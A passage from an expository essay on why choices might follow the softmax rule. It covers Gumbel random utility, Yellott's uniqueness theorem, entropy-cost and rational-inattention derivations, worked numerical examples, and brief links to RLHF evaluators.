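Yellott's proof starts with the same substitution, which turns the choice into a race. Each option has an alarm clock that rings at random, and the three clocks average 1, 2.718 and 7.389 rings per hour. The person takes the option whose clock rings first. The probability that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the total rate. Removing one clock doesn't change how often the other two ring, so the odds between them stay the same, as IIA requires.

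With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A is chosen exactly when X(B) − X(A) is less than u(A) − u(B), so the difference of two Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, which means it is below x with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The calculation also shows that the winning total has the same distribution whichever option wins, because the expression we integrated is the same for every option apart from the constant exp(u(i)). In the running example, the winning total averages 2.985. On average, then, a person who chooses the option worth 0 feels as good about it at the moment of choice as a person who chooses the option worth 2.

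Holman and Marley, two mathematical psychologists, discovered the Gumbel derivation but didn't publish it. Luce and Patrick Suppes reported it in 1965. Economists usually cite McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), a working paper that came out as a book chapter in 1974. McFadden called the Gumbel distribution "Weibull", a name now usually given to a different distribution, and Yellott calls it the double exponential.

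### Does the noise have to be Gumbel?

Luce and Suppes conjectured that no well-behaved noise distribution other than the Gumbel would produce IIA. Yellott and McFadden each proved this in the early 1970s with extra assumptions about the noise. Yellott's 1977 theorem does not need those assumptions. Suppose that each option's total is a fixed value plus a random term, that the random terms are independent draws from a single distribution, and that the difference between two draws has a continuous distribution that covers the whole line. Suppose also that IIA holds across all the choice sets one can form from three or more options, whatever their values. Then the random terms have a Gumbel distribution, up to a shift and a change of scale.

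The words "whatever their values" are necessary because any noise satisfies IIA when all the options are equally good. The main step of the proof uses the ratio h of two characteristic functions (a kind of Fourier transform), one for a candidate distribution and one for the Gumbel. If both distributions give the same three-way choice probabilities, then h(s)h(t) = h(s + t). This is Cauchy's equation again, and its only solutions here correspond to shifting the distribution left or right.

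Independence matters too, because without it the softmax rule can hold even when the noise isn't Gumbel. For example, a good mood might add the same random amount to every option's total. The noise is then no longer independent across options, but the added amount cancels when the person compares totals, so the softmax rule still holds whatever that amount's distribution.

The theorem also assumes that noise is added to value. Suppose instead that three options have 1, 2 and 5 lottery tickets, each ticket gets an independent random score from the same continuous distribution, and the person takes the option with the highest-scoring ticket. Each of the eight tickets is equally likely to score highest, so the choice probabilities are 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8, whatever that distribution is. This is the softmax rule, with the logarithm of an option's number of tickets as its value. Softmax choices alone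 are therefore not evidence of Gumbel noise. *Extreme values, invariance and choice probabilities* (Weibull, Lindberg and Mattsson, 2014) derives similar formulas for a wide class of distributions that includes this case.

With only two options, noise other than Gumbel can also produce softmax. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick showed in 1957 that independent noise gives Bradley–Terry exactly when the difference between two random terms is logistic. Gumbel noise meets this condition, and so does Gumbel noise flipped so that its long tail points to the left. Yellott also cites a 1964 construction by R. G. Laha that is neither, though he adds that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

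The table compares three kinds of noise in the running example. The normal noise has the scale that brings its pair probabilities closest to those of Bradley–Terry.

| Noise | 2 over 1 | 2 over 0 | P(worth 0) | P(worth 1) | P(worth 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| Flipped Gumbel | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.053 | 0.245 | 0.702 |
| Normal | 0.722 | 0.880 | 0.073 | 0.253 | 0.675 |

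Experiments that offer only two options at a time can't distinguish the first two rows. Under flipped Gumbel noise, the odds of choosing the option worth 1 over the option worth 0 are 2.7 when only those two are available and 4.6 when the third is added, so IIA fails.

The second row also applies when a person with ordinary Gumbel noise names the worst option instead of the best, because choosing the lowest total is the same as reversing both the values and the noise and then choosing the highest. They name the option worth 0 as the worst 70.2% of the time, while a softmax rule applied to the reversed values would give 66.5%. Luce had proved in 1959 that no model of this kind can satisfy IIA for both best and worst choices, except when all the options are equally good. Yellott avoids this by reversing the values but not the noise. This assumes that the person makes a fresh noisy judgement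 of how bad each option is, which is possible but would need evidence.

Even choices among three options don't always determine the noise distribution. Yellott conjectured in 1977 that they do, but *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (Yellott, 1978) refuted this with two rapidly oscillating distributions that no three-option experiment can tell apart. The result for Gumbel noise still holds.

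### Reasons for expecting Gumbel noise

The theorem identifies the noise needed to produce the softmax rule, so citing the softmax rule as the reason to believe in that noise would be circular. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay remark that nobody had given a clear economic or psychological justification for the noise, and they offer their costly-information model as a different foundation for the rule. Others had tried to justify the noise, though.

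Yellott himself gives one argument for Gumbel noise. Suppose a person chooses between coffee, tea and milk, and then between k identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases. Yellott proves that, among models with independent noise added to value, only Gumbel noise has this property for every k. If each cup has its own random term, the best cup of coffee is the one with the largest of k draws. The largest of k Gumbel draws is again Gumbel with the same spread, shifted up by log k for all three drinks. The largest of 100 normal draws, by contrast, varies less than half as much as a single draw, so the person would pick the drink they value most more often from the bigger menu.

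This premise is weaker than IIA, which counts in its favour. But the argument requires a separate random term for each identical cup, and I would expect most of the noise to concern coffee in general — 

a craving for it, say, which all the cups would share. In that case extra cups change nothing, whatever the distribution, and the argument no longer singles out the Gumbel. Duplicates cause the softmax rule other trouble as well, which needs separate treatment.

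The better-known argument for Gumbel noise comes from the statistics of extremes. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett showed in 1928 that the distribution of the largest of many independent draws can approach only three types, one of which is the Gumbel. If a person judges an option by the best of its many features, the noise might be Gumbel, just as the sum of many small influences is roughly normal.

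Suppose a person chooses a shopping district for the best shop in it, and that the shops' random terms follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is exp(−βx). The chance that the best of n shops exceeds the district's value by no more than (log n)/β + x is then

(1 − exp(−βx)/n)ⁿ,

which approaches exp(−exp(−βx)) as n grows. This is the Gumbel distribution, and the convergence is quick. At x = 0 the exact figure for 100 shops is 0.366 and the limit is 0.368. If every district has the same number of shops, the shift of (log n)/β cancels and the softmax rule follows. If one district has twice as many, its odds double.

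Leonardi (1982), in *The Structure of Random Utility Models*, works out the general conditions under which random utility produces softmax choice. The draws have to be independent and numerous, and the upper tail of their distribution has to fall off roughly exponentially, at a rate that becomes β. The shape of the rest of the distribution doesn't matter, so Leonardi warns against inferring the noise in individual valuations from softmax choices.

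Other tails give different results. The distribution of the largest of many uniform draws, or of many draws from a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Pareto, approaches one of the other two types. Normal draws do lead to the Gumbel, but with a β that grows with the number of draws, n, as √(2 log n). It is 3.0 for 100 draws and 4.3 for 10,000, and reaches 10 only at about 5 × 10²¹. The softmax rule may therefore fit well for any given number of normal draws, but a β estimated in a small city would be wrong for a large one. Leonardi adds that observed trips within cities seem to become more dispersed as the number of destinations grows, whereas normal draws would make them less dispersed.

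The extreme-value argument is reasonable for districts, since people go to a district for the best thing in it. It is much less convincing when the options are single items, such as essays. A reader's impression of an essay is probably the sum of many small influences, so by the central limit theorem the noise should be roughly normal, as Thurstone assumed.

### How much the choice between Gumbel and normal noise matters

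For a choice between two options, normal noise gives nearly the same probabilities as Gumbel noise over most of the range. With normal noise, the probability of choosing the better option is Φ(d/s), where d is the difference in utility and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two random terms. At s = 1.702, this curve stays within 0.01 of the logistic curve for every d.

| Difference in value | Gumbel noise | Normal noise |
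|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.961 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.9998 |

Telling 0.731 from 0.722 with reasonable confidence takes roughly 9,000 comparisons of the same pair, even if we already know the values. A table in Luce's 1959 book shows how close the two models are. Yellott describes a large body of pair-comparison data, published by R. Dawkins in 1969, that both models fit very well. A third model, which Dawkins proposed, also fits the data very well. A good fit to pair-comparison data is therefore poor evidence for the logistic curve in particular.

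The curves separate when people nearly always agree. At a difference of 6, people choose the worse option about once in 400 choices with Gumbel noise and about once in 4,700 with normal noise. When we infer values from choices, a person who prefers A in 88% of comparisons has a difference in value of about 2.0 under both models. At 99.9%, Bradley–Terry gives 6.9 and the normal model gives 5.3. The type of noise therefore changes the size of the largest inferred differences here, but not the ranking of the options.

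Normal and Gumbel noise also give similar probabilities for three-way choices, differing by no more than 0.02 in the earlier table. But normal noise violates IIA. The odds of choosing the option worth 1 over the option worth 0 are 2.6 when only those two are available, and 3.5 when the option worth 2 is added.

### Whose noise is it?

So far the random term has been the chooser's error, as in Thurstone's model. The person perceives value noisily, and would always take the best option if they perceived it accurately. In McFadden's reading, the person knows exactly what each option is worth, but the analyst knows only some of the reasons. An analyst who records the rent and size of three flats may not know that one of them is next door to the tenant's sister. The tenant's choice then looks random to the analyst but not to the tenant.

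The mathematics is the same whether the random term is a mistake, as on Thurstone's reading, or a real part of the option's value, as on McFadden's. On Thurstone's reading, the person in the running example gets 1.575 on average and loses 0.425 by choosing badly. On McFadden's, the person always takes what is best for them, so there is no loss and the average winning total of 2.985 is real value. A single option's random term averages 0.577, so the choice set is worth as much as a single option with a value of 2.408 before its random term is added.

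That figure is log S, the quantity V from Ziebart's causal-entropy model. It exceeds 1.575 by 0.832, the entropy of the choice. This is also why models with an entropy cost can produce the same probabilities as models with noise. McFadden's reading makes sense of the earlier example, in which V was higher for a door with three options worth 2 than for a door with one. Three options are better than one if each has hidden features that may suit the person, but the extra options add nothing if the noise is error.

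β also means different things on the two readings. It rises on McFadden's reading when the analyst records more of what matters to people, such as where their relatives live, and on Thurstone's when the person looks more carefully. An analyst who wants to give reliable people more weight should use β to do so only on Thurstone's reading, because on McFadden's a low β reflects gaps in the analyst's data.

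Repeating a choice can help distinguish the two readings of the noise. Suppose many people choose between options worth 2 and 1, and 73.1% take the better one. If the noise is perceptual error that varies independently between occasions, a person who faces the same choice again will give the same answer 60.7% of the time. If the noise consists of stable facts that the analyst can't see, the person will always give the same answer. When each person makes each choice only once, the two readings predict identical data. An analyst can also fit the formula without adopting either reading. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, describes such work as using, or misusing, the model without reference to its foundations in choice theory.

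## Costly deviation: softmax from an entropy price on choice

In a random utility model, the person has no control over the noise. But people can often make fewer mistakes by trying harder, for example by reading a contract twice. It can make sense to accept some mistakes to avoid the extra effort. On this view, a person who takes the worst of three options 9% of the time could do better, but the improvement isn't worth the effort.

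The idea took shape in game theory in the 1980s. Van Damme (1987), in *Control Costs*, studied players who can make mistakes less likely, but only at a cost. Stahl (1990), in *Entropy control costs and entropic equilibria*, made that cost proportional to the reduction in entropy relative to a player who makes no effort and picks every strategy with equal probability. Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, applied the idea to choice in general. Their decision maker has to make an effort to bring about any desired outcome, and subtracts the cost of that effort from the value obtained. Their axioms single out one cost function, under which the softmax rule is optimal.

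### The best compromise between value and effort

Let p0 be the default distribution, the probabilities with which the person would choose without any effort. The person picks choice probabilities p to maximise

Σ p(i) u(i) − (1/β) D(p‖p0).

The first term is the average value. The second is a penalty for departing from the default, equal to 1/β times the relative entropy.

The Lagrange multipliers from the maximum-entropy argument would solve this, but a shorter route also proves that the solution is unique. Define

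p*(i) = p0(i) exp(βu(i)) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(j) exp(βu(j)).

Taking logarithms gives u(i) = (1/β) log Z + (1/β) log(p*(i)/p0(i)). If we substitute this for u(i) in the objective, the p0 terms cancel and the objective becomes

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) D(p‖p*).

Only the last term depends on p, and relative entropy is zero only when the two distributions agree. So p* is the unique optimum, and any other p falls short of it by (1/β) D(p‖p*). When the default p0 is uniform, it cancels from the formula for p* and leaves the softmax rule.

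The table applies this to the options worth 0, 1 and 2, with an even default and β = 1.

| Way of choosing | Mean value | Cost | Net value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.309 |
| Softmax rule | 1.575 | 0.266 | 1.309 | 0 |
| Best option 57.5% of the time, otherwise random | 1.575 | 0.306 | 1.269 | 0.040 |
| Always the best option | 2.000 | 1.099 | 0.901 | 0.408 |

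At this price, always choosing the best option gives a lower net value than keeping the default. The highest attainable net value, 1.309, is (1/β) log Z, often called the log-sum-exp value. It approaches the average value under the default, which is 1 here, as β goes to zero, and the value of the best option as β grows.

When the default is uneven, choices reflect habit as well as value. Suppose the default probability is 0.8 for the option worth 0 and 0.1 for each of the others. At β = 1, the person takes the worst option 44% of the time and the best one only 41%. A developer who assumed an even default would conclude that the worst option was the best of the three, because the developer can infer only the sum βu(i) + log p0(i) from the choices. As Pitis notes, RLHF uses the same formula to train the AI system, with a penalty for departing from a reference model. The designers know p0 in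 that case because they picked the reference model, but they don't know an evaluator's habits.

An uneven default is compatible with IIA as long as adding or removing other options doesn't change the default odds between two options. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, point out that a new choice set may well change the default and may also change β.

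### A price on information or a limit on it

The same mathematics describes a person whose capacity for information is limited but has no explicit price. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) treats a consumer as a communication channel that can process a limited amount of information per decision. For a single decision in a known situation, the amount used is the relative entropy of the consumer's choices to their default. The textbook consumer, who always takes the best option, has infinite capacity, and a consumer with no capacity acts purely from habit.

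For one choice set, a limit on relative entropy is equivalent to a price, since 1/β is the Lagrange multiplier on the limit. In the running example a limit of 0.266 gives β = 1. Looser limits give higher values of β, because the relative entropy rises from 0.078 at β = 0.5 to 0.658 at β = 2. (Bhandari writes that it falls as β rises, which is a slip.)

A limit on capacity and a price on it have different effects across choice sets. A person who can use at most 0.266 on each choice will use all of it whenever there are two unequal options, and will pick the better one 84.8% of the time, whether it is better by 2 or by 0.01. The log-odds then don't depend on the size of the difference, so Bradley–Terry fails. With a fixed price, the log-odds rise in proportion to the difference. Limited capacity therefore leads to the developers' rule only if the person can save capacity on low-stakes choices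 for higher-stakes ones, so that one price applies to all of them.

### Axioms for the cost

Ortega and Braun use physics to motivate measuring effort by relative entropy. When a piston slowly squeezes a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature, the work it does is proportional to −log p. Knowing that the molecule is in that part of the box is information, so in this example information requires energy. They then consider a coin, a door and a train that someone has to set to a particular state. The work is again proportional to −log p, but with a larger constant for each.

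At room temperature, the minimum energy set by thermodynamics is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. People operate far above this minimum, since a brain uses about 20 joules per second. There is therefore no thermodynamic reason to expect the effort a person puts into a choice to be proportional to its relative entropy.

The axioms matter more. Ortega and Braun write ρ(A|B) for the cost of narrowing things down from B to the part of B where A also holds. They require that

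- the cost depends only on the conditional probability of A given B;
- the cost of narrowing down in two steps is the sum of the costs of the steps;
- narrowing down to something less probable costs more.

If f(p) is the cost of narrowing to something with probability p, the first two requirements imply f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). With the third, the only solution is f(p) = −(1/β) log p. For instance, narrowing eight equally likely options to one costs three times as much as narrowing two to one, because it takes three halvings.

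Each of the first two axioms rules out plausible cases. Under the first, going from complete uncertainty to 90% confidence has the same cost whether the question is which of two lines is longer or which of two essays is better. The second, additivity, holds for only some ways of searching. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, contrast searching a list item by item with repeatedly halving a sorted list. For 1,024 items, halving takes 10 comparisons, which matches the base-2 logarithm, but an item-by-item search can take about a thousand.

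Gottwald and Braun therefore start from a weaker requirement, that a cost should rise whenever probability moves from a less likely option to a more likely one. Many costs meet it, including some based on Tsallis and Rényi entropies, which generalise ordinary entropy. Unlike most of the alternatives, relative entropy gives a decision made in stages, such as choosing a cuisine and then a restaurant, a cost equal to the sum of the costs of its stages. For the wider family of measures called f-divergences, Gottwald and Braun show that the cost of the whole decision is at least that sum, so splitting a decision up can lower the total cost. They suggest that relative entropy may be the part of the cost that no strategy can remove. That would make it a natural benchmark, though an actual person's costs could be higher and follow a different formula.

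The step from the cost to the softmax rule also depends on what value means. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) picture deliberation as a search that shrinks the region of possibilities each option starts with. In the running example, the option worth 2 keeps its whole region, the option worth 1 keeps 36.8% and the option worth 0 keeps 13.5%. They then define an option's value, up to a constant, as minus the cost of shrinking its region. Since that cost is a logarithm, choice probabilities are exponential in value by definition, much as they were when we defined value as Luce's log odds. If we measure value independently, say in money, we need a further assumption to put it on the same scale as the cost of effort.

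### Choosing without knowing every value

To calculate p* a person needs Z, which depends on the value of every option. But a person who already knew every value could take the best option. Deciding how much effort a choice deserves also takes effort, which the person would have to weigh too, and so on without end. Ortega and Braun accept that this regress would defeat their account if the person had to solve the optimisation problem. On their account the person just searches until time or energy runs out, and only an observer describes this as a trade-off between value and cost.

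Their 2012 example of such a search is to draw options at random and keep the best one seen. In the running example, three draws from an even default give probabilities of 0.037, 0.259 and 0.704. More draws act like a higher β, but the procedure differs from the softmax rule, which multiplies the odds by the same factor for each step of 1 in value. Here the first step multiplies them by 7 and the second by only 2.7. The procedure uses only the ranking of the options, so it would give the same probabilities if the best option were worth 100. Ortega and Braun prove that this procedure and the softmax rule converge as the number of draws and β increase together. This is weak support, since both end up taking the best option almost every time.

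The version in Ortega and colleagues gives the softmax rule exactly. It uses rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution without first calculating its probabilities. The person draws an option from the default distribution, looks at its value u, and accepts it with probability exp(β(u − u_max)), where u_max is the value of the best option. If they reject it, they draw again.

In the running example, the acceptance probabilities are 0.135, 0.368 and 1 for the options worth 0, 1 and 2. The probability of drawing option i and accepting it is proportional to p0(i) exp(βu(i)), so the accepted option follows the softmax rule. The three acceptance probabilities average 0.501, so the search takes about 2 draws on average. It would still take about 2 if there were a million options, with a third at each value. In a simulation with a million options, Ortega and colleagues found that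 the number of options inspected rose roughly in proportion to β. They also note that this number doesn't depend on the number of options available when the distribution of values stays the same.

This answers the objection that a softmax chooser has to survey every option, but the person still has to know the value of the best option, or some number at least as high. They don't need to know which option that is. In the running example, a target of 3 is higher than necessary, so the probabilities stay correct but the search takes 5.4 draws on average. If the target is too low, the probabilities are wrong. With a target of 1, the person accepts either of the two better options whenever they draw it, and ends up choosing each 42% of the time. The person must also see the exact value of each option they draw.

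The acceptance rule already contains the exponential. If the person instead accepted each option with a probability equal to half its value, the final probabilities would be 0, 0.333 and 0.667. Rejection sampling can therefore carry out the softmax rule, but it is not a reason to use that rule over another.

A person trying to save effort would not search like this either. The searcher forgets earlier draws, and may turn down the option worth 1 and later settle for the option worth 0. If each draw costs 0.1, the softmax searcher gets an average of 1.575 from 2 draws on average, or 1.375 after costs. A person who holds out for the option worth 2 needs 3 draws on average and is left with 1.7. As the cost per draw rises, it becomes better to accept anything worth at least 1, and at still higher costs to accept the first option drawn. The softmax searcher's rule is not the best one at any cost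 per draw, so the cost that makes the softmax rule optimal is not a fixed fee for each option inspected.

### Which costs give the softmax rule

Ortega and colleagues remark in a footnote that any way of choosing is optimal for some objective. The softmax rule's optimality under an entropy cost is therefore evidence for the rule only if there is a separate reason to expect that cost. One way to look for such a reason is to work out what each possible cost implies about observable choices.

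Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, do this for a broad class of models. In an additive perturbed utility model, the person maximises

Σ [p(i) u(i) − c(p(i))],

where c is a convex function, the same for every option and every choice set. The softmax rule corresponds to c(p) = (1/β) p log p. At the maximum, u(i) + λ = c′(p(i)), where c′ is the derivative of c and λ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting this equation for two options gives

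u(i) − u(j) = c′(p(i)) − c′(p(j)).

Adding a third option to the choice set doesn't change the left side. Under IIA, both probabilities shrink by the same factor, so multiplying a probability by a given factor must change c′ by the same amount whatever the probability was. Only a logarithm has this property. Integrating gives c(p) = αp log p + γp + δ, which is the form in the theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues. The constants γ and δ don't affect choices because the probabilities sum to 1. Entropy is therefore the only cost in this class that satisfies IIA.

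Two other costs that Fudenberg and colleagues mention give quite different results. John Harsanyi used a logarithmic cost in 1973, and Robert Rosenthal implicitly assumed a quadratic one in 1989. The table shows the results of all three costs for the running example. Its last two columns give the odds of the option worth 1 over the option worth 0, first with all three options and then without the best one.

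| Cost c(p) | P(worth 0) | P(worth 1) | P(worth 2) | Odds, three options | Odds, two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p log p | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| −log p | 0.237 | 0.311 | 0.452 | 1.31 | 1.62 |
| p² | 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 | infinite | 3.00 |

With the quadratic cost, the person never chooses the option worth 0 when all three are available, but chooses it a quarter of the time when the best option is removed.

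In every model in this class, a person who picks one option more often than another in one choice set does so in every choice set that contains both. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the class consists of exactly the rules that satisfy a condition they call ordinal IIA, provided that every option has some chance of being picked and the choice sets include all those with two or three options. Ordinal IIA lets the odds between two options vary across choice sets, as long as some rescaling of the probabilities has ratios that stay the same. Costly effort of this kind therefore gives a stable ranking of the options, but the exponential form comes from IIA, as in Luce's argument, so someone who doubts IIA has no reason to prefer the entropy cost to the others.

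These models can also describe people who randomise on purpose, perhaps because they are unsure what they want and wish to guard against the worst case. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this leads to the same class of choice rules, and cite experiments in which people seem to randomise deliberately. Gumbel noise also gives exactly the same choice probabilities as the entropy cost, so choice frequencies alone can't show that a person is saving effort.

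### Pitis's theorem

Pitis derives the entropy term without assuming an additive cost. The theorem is about an artificial agent that acts repeatedly in a partly random environment. Pitis calls the randomness of the environment chance and the randomness in the agent's actions choice, and treats the two differently. For chance, Pitis keeps the usual axioms of expected utility, so a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes. If the same principle applied to choice, an agent using the softmax rule at β = 1 would value the choice set in the running example at 1.575, less than the option worth 2 on its own. Pitis instead assumes that being able to choose can be worth more than a lottery with the same probabilities.

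Two pairs of axioms govern choice. The first pair is a form of IIA:

- the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values;
- the probability of an option depends only on how much the choice set would lose in value without that option, a condition Pitis calls Value IIA.

The second pair requires that better options get higher probabilities and that improving an option never makes the choice set worth less.

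The proof has three steps. The first is the argument about multiplying odds given earlier, which shows that choice probabilities are exponential in value. The second step finds the value of a choice set. Let f(p) be the value lost by removing an option that the agent picks with probability p. If there are two options, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, we can build up the value of the set by starting from either one. So u(1) + f(p₂) = u(2) + f(p₁), and by the softmax rule

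f(p₁) − f(p₂) = u(1) − u(2) = (1/β) log(p₁/p₂).

One solution is f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p). Adding any function h with h(p) = h(1 − p) gives another solution, because the h terms cancel.

A third option removes this freedom. Starting from the first option, we can add the second and then the third, or the third and then the second, and the total must be the same. This gives an equation for h. If h had a maximum above zero at some probability p, then by this equation it would have the same value at the smaller probability p(1 − p), then at a still smaller one, and so on towards zero. But h is continuous, and h(0) = 0 because an option that the agent never picks adds nothing. So h can't be positive anywhere, and by the same reasoning it can't be negative.

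In the running example, then, removing the option worth 2 costs −log(1 − 0.665), or 1.094, while removing the option worth 0 costs only 0.094. Adding up such pieces gives the value of the whole set,

V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βu(j)),

which equals the average value plus 1/β times the entropy. In the running example this is the same 2.408 as on McFadden's reading of the noise.

The third step applies this to sequential decisions. Pitis has to assume that the agent averages over chance outcomes in the usual way even when another choice follows. The result is the soft Bellman equation, which is the recursion in Ziebart's causal-entropy model with future value discounted. It uses V where an ordinary Bellman equation uses the value of the best next action.

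Like the first step, the second step needs at least three options. With only two, h can be nonzero, so the value of the choice set isn't unique.

Value IIA is a strong assumption, as Pitis acknowledges, and much of the argument depends on it. One can instead assume an additive perturbed utility model, and the entropy term then follows from the result of Fudenberg and colleagues.

The theorem also supports the account of costly effort less directly than one might expect. A person who finds it costly to depart from an even default makes the same choices in the running example as Pitis's agent, but the choice set is worth 1.309 to the person and 2.408 to the agent, a difference of log 3. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, an earlier version of their article, point out that their approach, unlike the usual random utility approach, adjusts value for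 the number of options.

This adjustment matters when one choice leads to another. In the earlier example of two doors, Pitis's agent, like Ziebart's model, favours the door with three options worth 2 each over the door with one. For a person with an even default at each choice, both doors are worth 2, so the person takes each half the time. Adding an option worth 0 to a single option worth 2 raises the value of the choice set from 2 to 2.127 for the agent, but lowers it to 1.434 for the person, who now has to make an effort to avoid the bad option. The axioms rule out this drop, because they imply that an extra option never lowers a choice set's value, but many people would recognise the experience of being worse off with a longer list to go through.

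Pitis offers the axioms only as prescriptions for artificial agents, and a designer may have good reasons to adopt them. Under IIA, for instance, a designer can add or remove a system's actions without readjusting its preferences among the rest. But a designer can't make an evaluator satisfy the axioms, so the theorem gives no reason to expect evaluators to follow the softmax rule.

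## Rational inattention: softmax from the cost of learning what the options are worth

The account in which a person incurs a penalty for departing from a default assumes that they know what the options are worth, and it doesn't explain where the default comes from. Rational inattention addresses both problems. The person starts out unsure of the values and can learn more, but learning also incurs a penalty. They therefore stop before they are certain, and sometimes choose the wrong option. The default turns out to be the person's own average behaviour.

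The idea comes from the economist Christopher Sims, who supposed in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003) that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, as in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The limit is on how much people take in, however much information is available. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, give the example of the internet, which we could in principle read in full but from which we pick a few things. Many earlier models of imperfect information fixed the form of the noise in advance. In Sims's approach the person may choose any signal, and *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) describes the chosen one as the most valuable among all signals with no greater information content. Randomness in choice therefore follows from the theory and doesn't have to be assumed.

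Matějka and McKay applied this to choice from a finite list of options in 2015. An employer with several candidates, for example, decides how long to interview them and what to ask, and then hires one. In the model, the person has a prior, which gives a probability to every possible list of values u(1), …, u(n). They choose a signal, which can be a precise reading of one option, a vague impression of all of them, or a hint about which is best. Each unit of mutual information between the signal and the values reduces their payoff by λ, the information price. After receiving the signal, they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and take the option with the highest expected value.

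In an earlier model by Jörgen Weibull, Lars-Göran Mattsson and Mark Voorneveld, people can make their signal more precise at a cost, but they can't choose its shape. The model gives the softmax rule when the noise in the signal is Gumbel, but it doesn't explain why the noise would be Gumbel. Matějka and McKay don't assume a shape for the signal, but they do assume a particular formula for its cost.

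### From signals to choice probabilities

There are many possible signals, but most are wasteful. Suppose "A is slightly better" and "A is much better" are separate signals, and the person takes A after either. If they merged the two into "A is better", they would still take A and get the same value on average, but acquire less information. The best strategy therefore has at most one signal for each option, which amounts to a recommendation to take that option.

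This allows us to rewrite the cost. Mutual information is symmetric, so what the recommendation reveals about the values equals what the values reveal about the recommendation. Write P(i|u) for the probability of taking option i when the values are u, and P0(i) for the average of P(i|u) over the prior. P0(i) is the probability that the person takes option i, as judged before they learn anything. With E for an average over the prior, the person maximises

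E[Σ P(i|u) u(i)] − λ(H(P0) − E[H(P(·|u))]).

The bracketed term after λ is the entropy of the choice before one knows the values, minus its average entropy once one knows them. The term no longer involves signals.

To find the best P(i|u), take the derivative for one option and one list of values. Every term contains the prior probability of that list, which cancels, and we are left with

u(i) + λ(log P0(i) + 1) − λ(log P(i|u) + 1) − μ(u) = 0,

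where μ(u) is the multiplier that makes the probabilities for that list add up to 1. The first λ term appears because taking option i more often at these values also makes it more common overall. The two 1s cancel, and rearranging gives Matějka and McKay's theorem:

P(i|u) = P0(i) exp(u(i)/λ) / Σ P0(j) exp(u(j)/λ).

This is the formula for costly deviation, with 1/λ as the rationality coefficient and P0 as the default distribution. The difference is that P0 is now part of the solution. If we put the formula back into the objective, the person's average net value becomes

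E[λ log Σ P0(j) exp(u(j)/λ)],

and the best weights P0 are those that make this as large as possible. At the maximum, every option with a positive weight satisfies

E[exp(u(i)/λ) / Σ P0(j) exp(u(j)/λ)] = 1.

Matějka and McKay call this the normalisation condition. Multiplying both sides by P0(i) shows that the choice probabilities in the formula must average out to its weights. For an option with zero weight, the left side of the original equation must be at most 1. Maćkowiak and colleagues credit Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and John Leahy with proving that the two conditions together identify the solution.

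The choice rule keeps the same form under some changes to the cost of information. If the total cost rises with mutual information but not in proportion to it, λ is the marginal cost at the optimum. If the person instead has a fixed capacity for information, as in Sims's original version, λ is the multiplier on that constraint. But the developers' fixed β still requires λ to be the same in every choice problem, as with the entropy price.

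### When the weights are equal

The plain softmax rule follows if every option has the same weight. Matějka and McKay show that this happens under an exchangeable prior, which doesn't distinguish the options before the person examines any of them. Suppose the best weights for three such options were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Since the prior treats the options alike, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 would be just as good. But the average net value is strictly concave in the weights as long as the options sometimes differ in value, so a mixture of the two sets would be better than either. The best weights must therefore be equal, so they cancel out of the choice probabilities.

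The three doors from earlier hide options worth 0, 1 and 2 in an unknown order. With λ = 1, the choice probabilities and net value are the same as with an entropy penalty, a uniform default and β = 1.

In a smaller example, one of two options, A and B, is worth 1 and the other 0. Each is equally likely to be the better one, and λ is 0.5. The weights are one half each, so the person takes the better option with probability exp(2)/(exp(2) + 1), or 88.1%, for an expected payoff of 0.881. The information comes to 0.328 units and costs 0.164, which leaves a net value of 0.717. With no information, the person would get 0.5. Learning for certain which option is better would raise the payoff to 1 but cost 0.347, for a net value of 0.653.

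Under an exchangeable prior, the choice probabilities depend only on the actual values and λ, not on how likely the person thought those values were. An analyst therefore doesn't have to know anything about the prior except that it is exchangeable. The probabilities don't change with the prior because the person adjusts the signal in a way that exactly offsets the prior's effect. If the signal were fixed, a different prior would normally lead to different choices.

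Maćkowiak and colleagues write that choice takes the standard form if all options "happen to be equally attractive a priori". This condition requires more than equal average values. Suppose the person knows which of the three doors hides the option worth 1, but not which of the other two hides 2 and which hides 0. All three doors are worth 1 on average, but at λ = 1 the best weights are one half for each unknown door and zero for the known one. The person then takes the option worth 2 with probability 0.881 and the option worth 0 with probability 0.119, and never takes the option worth 1.

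### Paying by the question

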